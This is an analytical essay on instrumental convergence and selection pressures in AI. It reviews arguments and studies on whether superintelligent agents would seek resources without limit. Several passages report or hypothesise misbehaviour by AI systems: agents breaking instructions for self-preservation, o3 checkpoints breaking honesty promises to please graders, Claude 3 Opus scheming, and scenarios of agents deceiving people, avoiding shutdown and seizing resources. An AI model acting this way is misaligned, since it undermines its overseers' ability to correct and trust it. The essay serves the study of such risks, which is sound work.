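Jacob Cannell argues that human motives still serve fitness well, although low birth rates seem to show otherwise. He makes this case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay on whether the human case is a warning for people building AI. He thinks evolution should be judged by its results, and that humans have been enormously successful. He scores their success at more than 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually turned a species away from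 reproduction, he would expect archaeologists to find the ruins of intelligent species that had stopped breeding, but they have found none.

Cannell also thinks that many people have consciously wanted descendants. He mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines and the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply". He argues that if other motives stopped producing enough children, genes that made people want children would become more common.

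Readers of the essay objected that the size of the human population is the wrong measure. A gene can spread by helping its carriers outbreed their neighbours even if it makes the whole species less numerous, as gulping spread among the sippers. By that standard, people pass up obvious opportunities to spread their genes. One reader suggested that if men wanted to do so, they would pay their life savings to become sperm donors. Cannell replied that it does not matter whether individuals pursue fitness as long as the species thrives.

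The readers' measure is better for judging what people want, since wants belong to individuals. But Cannell's figures show that a species can become extremely numerous even when its members' motives serve fitness only roughly. For example, before cheap, reliable contraception, people who wanted sex usually had children whether or not they planned to.

One of Cannell's defenders pointed out that the world still averaged 2.3 births per woman, above the replacement rate. That argument has become weaker. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than the United Nations does. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, calculate that if birth rates stay below replacement, four-fifths of all the people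 who will ever live have already been born, and the population would exceed two billion for only about 400 years in total.

Even so, this is not yet the extinction that Cannell would count as failure. If women averaged 1.5 births and replacement took 2.1, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last. A population of nine billion would take around 27 generations, or about 800 years, to fall below a million, and much could change in that time.

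### Will selection raise birth rates again?

People who have more children pass on more of whatever led them to do so, whether through genes or upbringing. Suppose 1% of the population belongs to a group that averages three children per woman, while everyone else averages 1.5. The group doubles relative to the rest each generation, so it makes up half the population after 6.6 generations, or about 200 years. By then the total population has fallen to about 30% of its original size, but it is growing again.

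This assumes that all the children in the group have large families themselves. If some adopt the habits of the majority, the group keeps growing only if more than 70% of its children stay, because 70% of three is 2.1. In Uppsala, family size was barely inherited. People whose parents had seven or more children had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people whose parents had one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This was partly because more of those from large families died young.

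Social influence also makes a recovery in birth rates less likely. Birth rates are falling in both religious and secular societies, so a strong tradition of large families may not be enough to protect a group from the decline. According to a news report by IPS, countries whose birth rates fell below replacement have continued to have low rates, particularly those that reached 1.5 children per woman or less. An idea about the right number of children can spread through a country within one generation, while genes usually take many generations to become common.

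Genetic selection has not stopped, though. Goodman and colleagues report that selection for having a first child earlier is one of the most consistent findings in modern populations. Contraception may also have changed which motives selection favours. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists the theory that selection has not had time to adapt human minds to a world where people can have sex without having children. When few people could prevent pregnancy, a strong wish for children had less effect on how many children people had. Now that many can, people with that wish should leave more descendants than people who only want sex, and any genes that strengthen it should spread.

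Selection will therefore probably raise birth rates eventually if people continue to differ in how much they want children and pass those differences on. But this could take centuries, and the conditions that affect family size may change many times before then. A recovery in birth rates would also fall well short of Hanson's prediction that people will come to value resources as a means to more descendants. Someone who wants four children needs more resources than someone who wants two, but still needs only a limited amount. Selection would have to keep favouring larger families for much longer before people wanted as many descendants as possible.

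## Whether a superintelligence would seek resources without having evolved

The studies of yeast, peacocks and Swedish families all concern agents that natural selection produced, but a superintelligence might not have evolved. Bostrom points out that an intelligent alien presumably would have, so it would be no surprise if it cared about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, where a final goal is one that an agent has for its own sake.

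If the thesis is right, the history of life is a poor guide to a superintelligence's final goals. But step 4 of the argument, that superintelligent agents will want resources without limit, could still be true if more resources always helped such agents achieve those goals.

### From goals to resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) writes that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

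The argument relies on four premises:

- The agent has a goal and takes whatever actions it expects to achieve that goal best.
- With more resources, it could achieve the goal better or more reliably.
- The extra resources are worth more to it than whatever it gives up or risks to get them.
- Nothing else it wants rules out getting them.

None of these premises involves ancestors or reproduction. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word suggests an inner urge. He notes that people don't have a drive to file tax returns, although filing them helps people with many different goals stay out of trouble.

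Omohundro also derives an efficiency drive. An improvement takes effort once and helps for as long as the agent exists, so the chess robot has a reason to improve its search algorithm early. It should also move resources between its parts until an extra unit would help equally in any of them. If adding a processor to search would lead to three more wins a day, but adding it to memory would lead to only one, the robot should move processors from memory to search until the two gains match. In an earlier paper, Omohundro (2007) predicts that this drive would lead to data compression and atomically precise structures.

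Natural selection raises yield only under some conditions, but an agent that can redesign itself has a reason to get more of what it wants from each unit of resource whenever the improvement is worth the effort. Omohundro (2009) adds in *AGI-08 Talk* that competitors in nature or in a market put pressure only on weaknesses they currently exploit. A self-improving AI could look for weaknesses that no one has exploited yet. It might also correct a waste of one part in a million, which is too small for selection to remove reliably in a mammal.

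Such an agent would still seek more resources if it used them more efficiently. Suppose the chess robot wins 10 games a day with each computer it has, and better software raises that to 20. Another computer would then add 20 wins a day instead of 10, so it would be worth twice as much to the robot. Yeast that respires leaves sugar for its neighbours because it takes sugar in slowly, but the robot has no comparable reason to leave computers for anyone else.

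People gather far more than they need, and Bostrom attributes much of this to the pursuit of status, mates and influence. He argues that a superintelligence with no rivals to impress could still want more than the computing power needed to run its own mind, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thought, backup systems and defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect it. However, he accepts that agents may not find more resources worth having if they lack easy ways to gather and use them, or if competitors have already taken what is within reach.

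### When an agent would stop

Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips could seek resources without limit. After making them, it could check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop.

A simple formula shows how much depends on cost. Suppose an agent with r units of resources has this chance of success:

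1 − e^(−r/10)

Let success be worth 1 to the agent, and let each unit of resources cost it c. An extra unit then adds about e^(−r/10)/10 to its chance of success. The agent stops when this gain has fallen to c, which happens at:

r = 10 ln(1/(10c))

If a unit costs 0.001, the agent stops at about 46 units, with a 99% chance of success. If a unit costs 0.000001, it stops at about 115, with a 99.999% chance. Cutting the cost by a factor of a thousand therefore multiplies the number of units it acquires by only 2.5. If units cost nothing, it never stops.

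Agents with other goals respond very differently when resources become easier to obtain. The table compares this nearly satiable goal with one whose value grows ever more slowly as resources increase (0.1 × ln r) and two whose value rises in proportion to resources, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

| Value of the resources to the agent | Units taken if each costs 0.001 | Units taken if each costs 0.000001 |
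|---|---|---|
| Nearly satiable, as above | 46 | 115 |
| Each doubling adds about 0.07 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each unit adds 0.01 | All it can get | All it can get |
| Each unit adds 0.00001 | None | All it can get |

The agent in the second row is never fully satisfied, but it still stops acquiring resources at some point. Its demand grows a thousandfold when resources become a thousand times easier to acquire.

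The type of goal also affects which risks are worth taking. Suppose an agent with 46 units can gamble them on an even chance of getting a million units or losing everything. The gamble would lower the nearly satiable agent's chance of success from 99% to 50%, so it refuses. An agent that values every unit equally accepts, because it expects 500,000 units on average instead of 46. An attempt to seize the world's resources would probably be a similar gamble. The nearly satiable agent would attempt it only if it were more than 99% sure of winning.

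The meaning of "cost" is less clear for an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. It doesn't mind hard work, so only things that make the paperclips less likely count as costs. If each extra unit brings a one-in-a-million risk of provoking somebody into destroying the paperclips, the agent again stops at about 115 units. But it might also be able to use extra resources for defences that reduce the risk, which could give it a reason to continue.

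### Drawing goals at random

Instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested it by drawing goals at random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. A number for each possible world, or complete way that things could turn out, represents how much she likes it. The random draw meets three conditions:

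- On average, Sia likes every world equally.
- Her liking for a world is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she likes one world gives no information about how much she likes another.

Sia chooses the act with the highest expected value, which is her liking for each world multiplied by the probability that the act leads to it, added up over all the worlds. Gallow proves that for any two acts, she is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. When she has more than two acts to choose from, or makes several choices in a row, three biases appear:

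- **Leaving less to chance.** The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, and an average is less likely to be extremely good. Suppose Sia can choose one certain outcome or either of two gambles, each with four equally likely outcomes of its own. If her likings follow a bell curve, she chooses the certain outcome about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%.
- **Preserving desires.** Suppose Sia can choose between two prizes, or can first change her desires in a way that will make her take the first prize. Keeping her desires leaves two possible results open, while changing them leaves one. If all three results are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.
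- **Keeping options.** If Sia sees five prizes on five successive days and can take only one, she takes the first only if she likes it best. She therefore waits on the first day 80% of the time.

Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take time and probably fail. If a superintelligence's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources at little cost. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the agent's desires.

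A bias towards keeping options isn't a bias towards survival either. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a randomly chosen Sia is more likely to play. Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the claim in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

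A reader commenting on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that none of the models includes an action like acquiring resources, which puts an agent in a better position for later. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, in which an agent acts a million times. Each ordinary action changes one number by 0.01, but an agent that first improves its technology can change numbers by 0.1. The reader expected improving technology first to be the better choice for most random goals.

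Gallow replied that either of any two complete plans would still be equally likely to be the better one. Plans that start by gaining power have an advantage because there are more of them, but they may also leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which effect would be larger. The reader answered that instrumental convergence is about first steps, and that most of the best plans could share a first step even if no complete plan is more likely than another to be the better one.

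Both statements can be true. Suppose an agent wants to reach one of 100 towns, each equally likely to be its goal. It can reach ten of them on foot and all of them by car. A particular walk to one town and a particular drive to another are equally likely to take it where it wants to go. But the agent must first fetch the car for 90 of the 100 possible goals.

This assumes that the agent cares only about where it ends up, whereas Gallow allows Sia to care about every detail of how she gets there. Suppose there are 100 towns, and Sia can choose from 100 walking routes, all leading to the ten nearest towns, and 100 drives, one to each town. If her liking for each of the 200 journeys is set separately and at random, she is as likely to walk as to drive. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the third condition, which other readers criticised, arguing that an agent should value similar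 worlds similarly.

The critics' assumption seems more realistic for an AI that people build to get results. An AI that wants to cure a disease probably cares more about whether patients recover than about the exact sequence of events along the way. But Gallow is right that usefulness alone doesn't determine what an agent will do. An agent that could walk to town, for example, does better to walk if the car's owner is likely to fight back.

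### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions the premise that more resources would help. An agent has an instrumental reason to act only if the action promotes one of its goals. Sharadin points out that promoting a goal usually means making it more likely, which requires a comparison with some alternative.

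The right comparison is hard to find. Suppose a job applicant will be hired if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but it doesn't improve his chances compared with not writing to the head, because he would otherwise write to the dean. Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative. Writing to the head promotes the applicant's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would reject him, but not compared with writing to the dean.

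Sharadin then applies this to resources, arguing that seeking extreme amounts promotes almost any goal compared with seeking none, but that agents will rarely face that choice. If they do, people could remove the danger by guaranteeing them a moderate amount. It would be more worrying if agents almost always had a reason to prefer extreme amounts to moderate ones, but for many goals they don't. A dollar buys a stick of gum as surely as a million dollars does, and someone who wants to be middle-class should avoid the million.

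Some philosophers instead think that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. Sharadin argues that gathering resources does not promote most goals on this account either. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach gets closer to its goal by counting another grain, but not by buying another beach house.

Sharadin's argument is less persuasive for open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. He replies that no one has shown such goals to be common among possible superintelligences. He adds that seeking extreme amounts of resources may be harder than seeking moderate amounts, and may fail more disastrously, even if having them would be useful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues instead that extreme resources would promote many open-ended goals better than moderate resources would. It contrasts the goal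 of maximising pleasure, which has no limits in time or space, with the goal of having fun tonight.

The earlier calculation mostly supports Sharadin about satiable goals. Going from 46 units to 115 raises the agent's chance of success by only about one percentage point, so a small downside is enough to stop it from seeking more. But the gain isn't zero, so an agent that could get more resources with almost no downside would still take them. For goals whose value rises in proportion to resources, the critics are right unless seeking more is too risky. Whether a superintelligence would seek more resources therefore depends on which goals it is likely to have, and drawing goals at random is a poor way to predict them.

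### Odd goals and large appetites

Developers mostly train AI systems rather than writing their goals by hand. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its score. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that this training is likely to produce strange goals, much as natural selection produced proxy motives.

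Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves a model's score soonest, just as natural selection gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts rather than an understanding of winter. Developers who reward a chatbot when users approve of its answers may want it to help people, but users also approve of flattery, and the training data don't clearly separate helping from flattering. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is why some chatbots have flattered users even when the flattery fed their psychosis. They expect a superintelligence trained this way to have many odd drives its developers never intended.

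Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that even if most of an AI's odd drives were satiable, a single insatiable one could lead it to use any amount of resources. Many human wants are satiable. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but someone with enough oxygen doesn't stockpile it. If the same person also wants to make the world as good as possible, their wants as a whole have no limit.

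An AI with more drives is more likely to have an insatiable one. If each drive has a 5% chance of being insatiable, an AI with 10 drives has a 40% chance of having at least one insatiable drive, and an AI with 50 drives has a 92% chance. These figures assume that the chances are independent, but the same training shapes all the drives and might make most of them satiable or most insatiable.

An insatiable drive also has to be strong enough to outweigh what the agent gives up to satisfy it. In the last row of the table, each unit adds only 0.00001 to what the agent values. The agent takes nothing when it must give up 0.001 per unit, but takes everything it can when it must give up only 0.000001. One unbounded drive is therefore enough if a superintelligence gives up very little to acquire resources. This is plausible for an agent with very advanced technology, but it is a further assumption.

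Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that satiable goals can lead to extreme behaviour. An AI that wants to paint one car red could keep using energy to make sure the car is red and to stop anyone from painting it blue. A satiable goal can also take vast resources to satisfy, since an agent might be content only once it has a galaxy. An AI that needed only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and might make the planet uninhabitable while gathering materials. Similarly, humans have endangered chimpanzees mostly to get land and wood, not out of hatred.

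*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that broad instrumental goals are useful. It argues that an agent that strictly maximised one quantity would have too many possible plans to evaluate, and pursuing something as broad as "resource acquisition" would make the problem worse. Every solution can create new problems. For example, replacing a building's wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal can rust. This is a serious difficulty for an agent that tries to find the best possible plan, but an agent can seek resources by following a merely good plan, as companies do when they try to make money without evaluating every way of doing so.

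### Building agents that can have enough

Some researchers want to give AI systems more modest goals. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends replacing optimising with satisficing, which means seeking a good-enough option rather than the best one. It also suggests restricting data centres' energy use and setting budgets for computing power.

Satisficing, or accepting any plan that is good enough, doesn't by itself rule out extreme plans. If a plan has to make at least 32 paperclips, one that makes a billion also qualifies. A useful rule would have to limit a plan's resource use and side effects as well as set the standard it must reach.

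In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, to make AI systems lazy. They point out that a lazy person might gladly build a hard-working servant to do everything for them. Developers could train an AI not to put too much effort into its tasks, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict that it would learn this only superficially and would stop holding back as it became superintelligent. They think a mind that pushes the world in one direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes a little, stops, and never builds anything that pushes harder. This is their reading of past research, and nobody has been able to test it on a superintelligence. They also expect companies to avoid lazy AI because it would be less profitable.

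Another option is to give AI systems some of what they want. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences if they take few resources to satisfy. The proposal applies as long as developers don't catch the AI behaving dangerously and satisfying its preferences doesn't make it much less useful or risk giving it more ambitious goals.

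The earlier gamble shows why this might work. A nearly satiable agent with no resources has no chance of success, so an even chance of seizing a million units looks attractive. If developers give it 46 units, the same gamble would cut its chance of success from 99% to 50%. The main drawback is that an AI may have preferences that take few resources to satisfy and also want to disempower its developers. Once it no longer has to work to satisfy those preferences, it can concentrate on disempowering the developers.

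### Tests on current models

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restates the theoretical argument as it applies to systems that maximise reward, and adds that instrumental goals have already emerged in experiments designed to reveal them. Such experiments can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, or if a dramatic scenario prompts it to play the part of a dangerous AI.

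*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tries to avoid these problems by giving AI agents realistic, low-stakes tasks in a computer terminal. It measures how often agents violate human instructions in order to do something useful for goals such as self-preservation. Eight versions of the set-up vary conditions such as whether anyone is monitoring the agent, how clear the instructions are, how much is at stake and whether an honest route to success is blocked.

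Most of the tested models behaved this way, but rarely. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points after adjustment, when the agent could not complete its task without the forbidden behaviour. Emphasising that success was critical had no comparable effect.

The agents broke instructions more often when the alternative was failure, which fits Sharadin's point that an agent's reasons depend on its alternatives. The differences between models also suggest that training strongly affects whether an agent acts on an instrumental reason. But the benchmark covers instrumental behaviour in general, so its figures don't measure how strongly agents seek resources. An agent with a small task may also have little use for extra resources, so its restraint is weak evidence about a superintelligence with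 an open-ended goal.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) looks at how such tendencies relate to training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The study uses checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3, which are copies saved at different points in its training. One prompt tells the model to help organise a climate conference and gives it the primary goal of having the greatest possible positive impact on climate action. A second language model scores the response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows a particular unrequested behaviour, such as acquiring resources, deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

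Comparing checkpoints tests the theory more directly than comparing finished models from different companies, because it can show whether instrumental behaviour becomes more common as training rewards success. But the scores depend on the second model's judgement. They also measure a model's stated response to a situation, which may differ from what it would do if it had money to spend or computers to control.

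## How selection and imitation shape AI systems

Selection can act on AI systems in two ways. Companies copy and sell the systems that do best, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Either process might produce systems that seek more resources, even if no developer intended this.

### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means pursuing one's own interests with little regard for humans. He thinks AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they vary, some are more successful than others, and people keep and copy features of the successful ones.

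He illustrates the argument with a story about companies that give AI agents constraints and goals, such as planning a marketing campaign. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent tends to do better because it has all the first agent's options and can also break the law when that helps. Other companies must copy this approach or lose business. After months without mistakes, companies stop checking their agents' work and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire staff. Agents that deceive people, gain influence and avoid shutdown are more successful still. One careful developer cannot stop this, because other developers' agents will outcompete its own.

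Hendrycks expects selection to work quickly, since millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. Eventually AI systems would design their successors, and people would lose control over the next generation's goals.

More options help only an agent that uses them well. Suppose breaking a rule earns 10 if nobody notices but loses 200 in fines and customers if somebody does. Breaking it is profitable on average only if the chance that somebody notices is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. An agent that often mistakes a 10% risk for a 1% risk would earn more if it couldn't break the rule. Customers may also prefer an agent they know cannot cheat them, just as the owner who loved selling gained because her rival knew this. As with any visible motive, the advantage lasts only if the limit is hard to fake.

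### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They use a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately individuals reproduce their traits, whether small changes in design make small differences to fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Some populations are typical Darwinian cases and others, such as empires, are marginal. Empires grow at different rates, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced.

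Boudry and Friederich think AI development differs from the typical case in several ways.

| | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Perhaps copying errors, perhaps deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from other lineages, as developers borrow ideas |
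| Foresight | None | Designers predict the effects of changes |

When AI companies borrow designs from one another, the lineages of their systems mix. If one company finds a better design and its rivals adopt it within a month, the first company's systems gain little lasting advantage. But borrowing doesn't rule out natural selection, since bacteria also swap genes between lineages and still evolve by it. Borrowing can also spread harmful traits. For example, a method of misleading inspectors could pass from one company's systems to another's if it makes systems look better.

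Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. A mutation has to appear in a living animal before selection can remove it, but an engineer can reject a bad design before building it.

### Breeding for docility

They compare AI development with domestication, in which breeders may select for docility, obedience and a lack of aggression. When farmers breed from their tamest animals, genes for tameness spread. Biologists can call those genes "selfish" in the technical sense that they are good at getting copied, but the animals that carry them are gentle. Intense competition to be copied therefore doesn't have to produce aggressive individuals.

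There is some evidence that developers can select for comparable traits. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could make a model more truthful and more corrigible (willing to accept correction), and that the improvement carried over to other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 rounds, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts. The model improved in subjects the training had not covered and became better at resisting prompts to adopt a harmful persona. They got much weaker results with other models, and suspect that their training data were not good enough and that newer models had less room to improve.

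A farmer can usually see whether a bull is aggressive, but a developer may find it harder to tell whether an AI is honest. In a scenario that Redwood Research discusses, developers punish an AI whenever they catch it misbehaving, and so select for misbehaviour that is harder to detect. Suppose that an AI misbehaves in 100 ways, of which 99 are clumsy and one is careful. Each round of training has a 90% chance of removing each clumsy way, but only a 10% chance of removing the careful one. After three rounds, an average of 0.83 ways remain, and the careful one accounts for 88% of that average. The AI is much safer, but any remaining misbehaviour is probably the kind that developers find hardest to detect.

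Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's argument. They agree that if superintelligent systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, selection would favour those best at staying alive and eliminating competitors, which would put human societies in grave danger. In Hendrycks's account, people start by choosing between systems and end up losing control of them. The main disagreement is therefore about whether competition will push people to stop deciding which systems reproduce.

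### What the market rewards

Boudry and Friederich also argue that a ruthless market need not produce the same traits as blind selection, and they compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation. Airlines compete hard on price, but an airline whose planes crash soon loses customers. This pressure protects customers better than it protects everyone else. A company that buys an AI marketing agent wants it to be honest with the company, but may not mind if it misleads the public. The market is therefore more likely to produce AI systems that are loyal to their buyers than ones that care about people in general.

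The market also favours agents that use less computing power, because computing power costs money, but customers may value speed too. Suppose one agent finishes a task in an hour using 10 units of computing power, while another takes three hours and uses 4. At $1 per unit, the slower agent saves $6 but takes two hours longer, so it is the better buy only if each hour of waiting costs the customer less than $3.

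Whether agents share a resource also matters, as it did for the microbes. If managers give each agent its own computing budget and copy those that do the most with it, they select for yield, as the droplets did. If all the agents draw on one budget and managers copy whichever finishes the most tasks, an agent can win by taking computing power before the others do.

An agent that uses less computing power on each task can still use more in total. If it learns to do a task with half the computing power, and the lower price leads customers to order three times as many tasks, total use rises by 50%.

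### Training as selection

Selection also takes place inside a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. A pattern is fit if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. Three kinds of motive could be equally fit in a simple version of the theory:

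- **Reward-seeking.** The AI wants a high score, or something close to it.
- **Scheming.** The AI wants something in the long term, such as paperclips, and scores well so that developers will deploy it with its goal intact.
- **A mixture of narrow motives.** The AI wants different things in different situations, such as passing tests when it writes code and pleasing the user when it chats.

All three could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. The schemer would have a reason to seek power and resources, because they help with almost any long-term goal. The reward-seeker might be content with its score. The mixture could want almost anything, or very little. We therefore can't tell from high scores whether training has produced a desire for more resources.

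Efficiency affects which motive a model is likely to develop, but saving reasoning time and saving parameters can have opposite effects. If training penalises long reasoning, it may favour reward-seekers over schemers, because a schemer also has to work out how a high score serves its plans. Narrow habits are even faster, but a model has a limited number of parameters, and one general motive may take up fewer of them than hundreds of narrow habits.

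Training can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries. Many current models probably finish training without cheating in ways that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that the theory leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

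A model can get high scores without reasoning about its grader. At the extreme, it could memorise a good action for every training task. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model similar to the replicator equation to work out when reasoning about reward would spread anyway. It predicts that this is more likely when training covers a greater variety of tasks, or "environments", because working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them, unlike a trick that may work in only one.

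A simplified example shows how this could work. A model's reward-seeking habit first appears in one attempt in 10,000, and each round of training raises the odds of that habit by 1% as long as it scores better than the alternative. In each environment, the model can also learn a local trick that works just as well, but this takes 200 rounds of practice there. The rounds are divided equally among the environments, and the reward-seeking habit carries over fully between them.

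| Number of environments | Rounds until the local tricks catch up | Attempts that are reward-seeking by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 800 | 22% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 68% |
| 10 | 2,000 | Over 99.9% |

With one environment, the trick catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, but with ten, the model gets so little practice in each that the general habit of reward-seeking takes over first.

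*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that learning the local trick doesn't make a reward-seeking approach any better. One reader objected that narrow motives might draw a model's attention to the best strategies and so help it learn faster. Another argued that if reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skills, a model may do better by just improving those skills.

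Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several models and training set-ups. Such measurements could help researchers compare and test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

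### Measuring reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader acts just like one that wants to help, as long as the grader rewards helping. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They used training because a capable model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognised a test.

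They applied this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

| | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
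| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also sided with the grader over users or developers more often on coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that training made the models more responsive to graders in particular, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

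Training a model to cheat also had a large effect. On average, the documents shifted the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on its tests.

The effect did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. Whether reinforcement learning strengthens reward-seeking therefore probably depends on the model and on how developers train it.

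### Reward is not the same as resources

A reward-seeker doesn't necessarily want resources. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* treats wanting high scores and wanting things like knowledge, power and resources as separate possible results of training. Developers can give an AI the highest possible score using almost no resources. Redwood Research compares a desire for reward to hunger, which most people can now satisfy cheaply and which is compatible with being a good person, although nearly anyone might steal to avoid starving.

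How much a reward-seeker would want depends on which reward it seeks. Suppose the top score for each task is 1. An AI that cares only about its current task can't gain anything more once it is sure of getting 1, but an AI that wants the highest possible total over all the tasks it will ever do could always gain from another computer, because it could run more tasks.

An AI may also want reward as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which want approval for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which seek approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. Their test can't distinguish the two, because both do what they think the grader rewards. The late o3 checkpoint's broken promises are therefore good evidence that it responded to its grader, but they don't show that it wanted power or resources.

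### Motives copied from people

Language models also acquire behaviour by imitation. They first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Natural selection shaped the motives of the people who wrote most of that text. To predict what a jealous rival or an ambitious banker will say next, a model has to reproduce the effects of jealousy and ambition. It could therefore come to act on human motives even though it has no ancestors that competed for food or mates.

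However, greed is only one of the motives a model could copy. Human text also contains a lot of generosity, religion and love of beauty. A model that perfectly copied the answers in Bain and Bongiorno's survey would choose the $100 billion prize less than a quarter of the time.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus sometimes schemes to protect animal welfare or, in certain situations, its own harmlessness, though it rarely schemes in general. Neither aim requires the model to gather resources without limit.

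Imitation also makes a model's statements about its own wants hard to interpret. Redwood Research's proposal describes two trials that offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of payments to find out what it wanted. In one, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 if it completed the task. In the other, it refused to choose and denied having hidden preferences. A model with no lasting wants might answer like this, but so might one that had learned which answers people approve of.

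Human text will probably influence models less as developers do more reinforcement learning. For now it still strongly affects what models do, so a theory based only on which behaviour earns the most reward is likely to mispredict their behaviour.

### Would competition favour intelligence itself?

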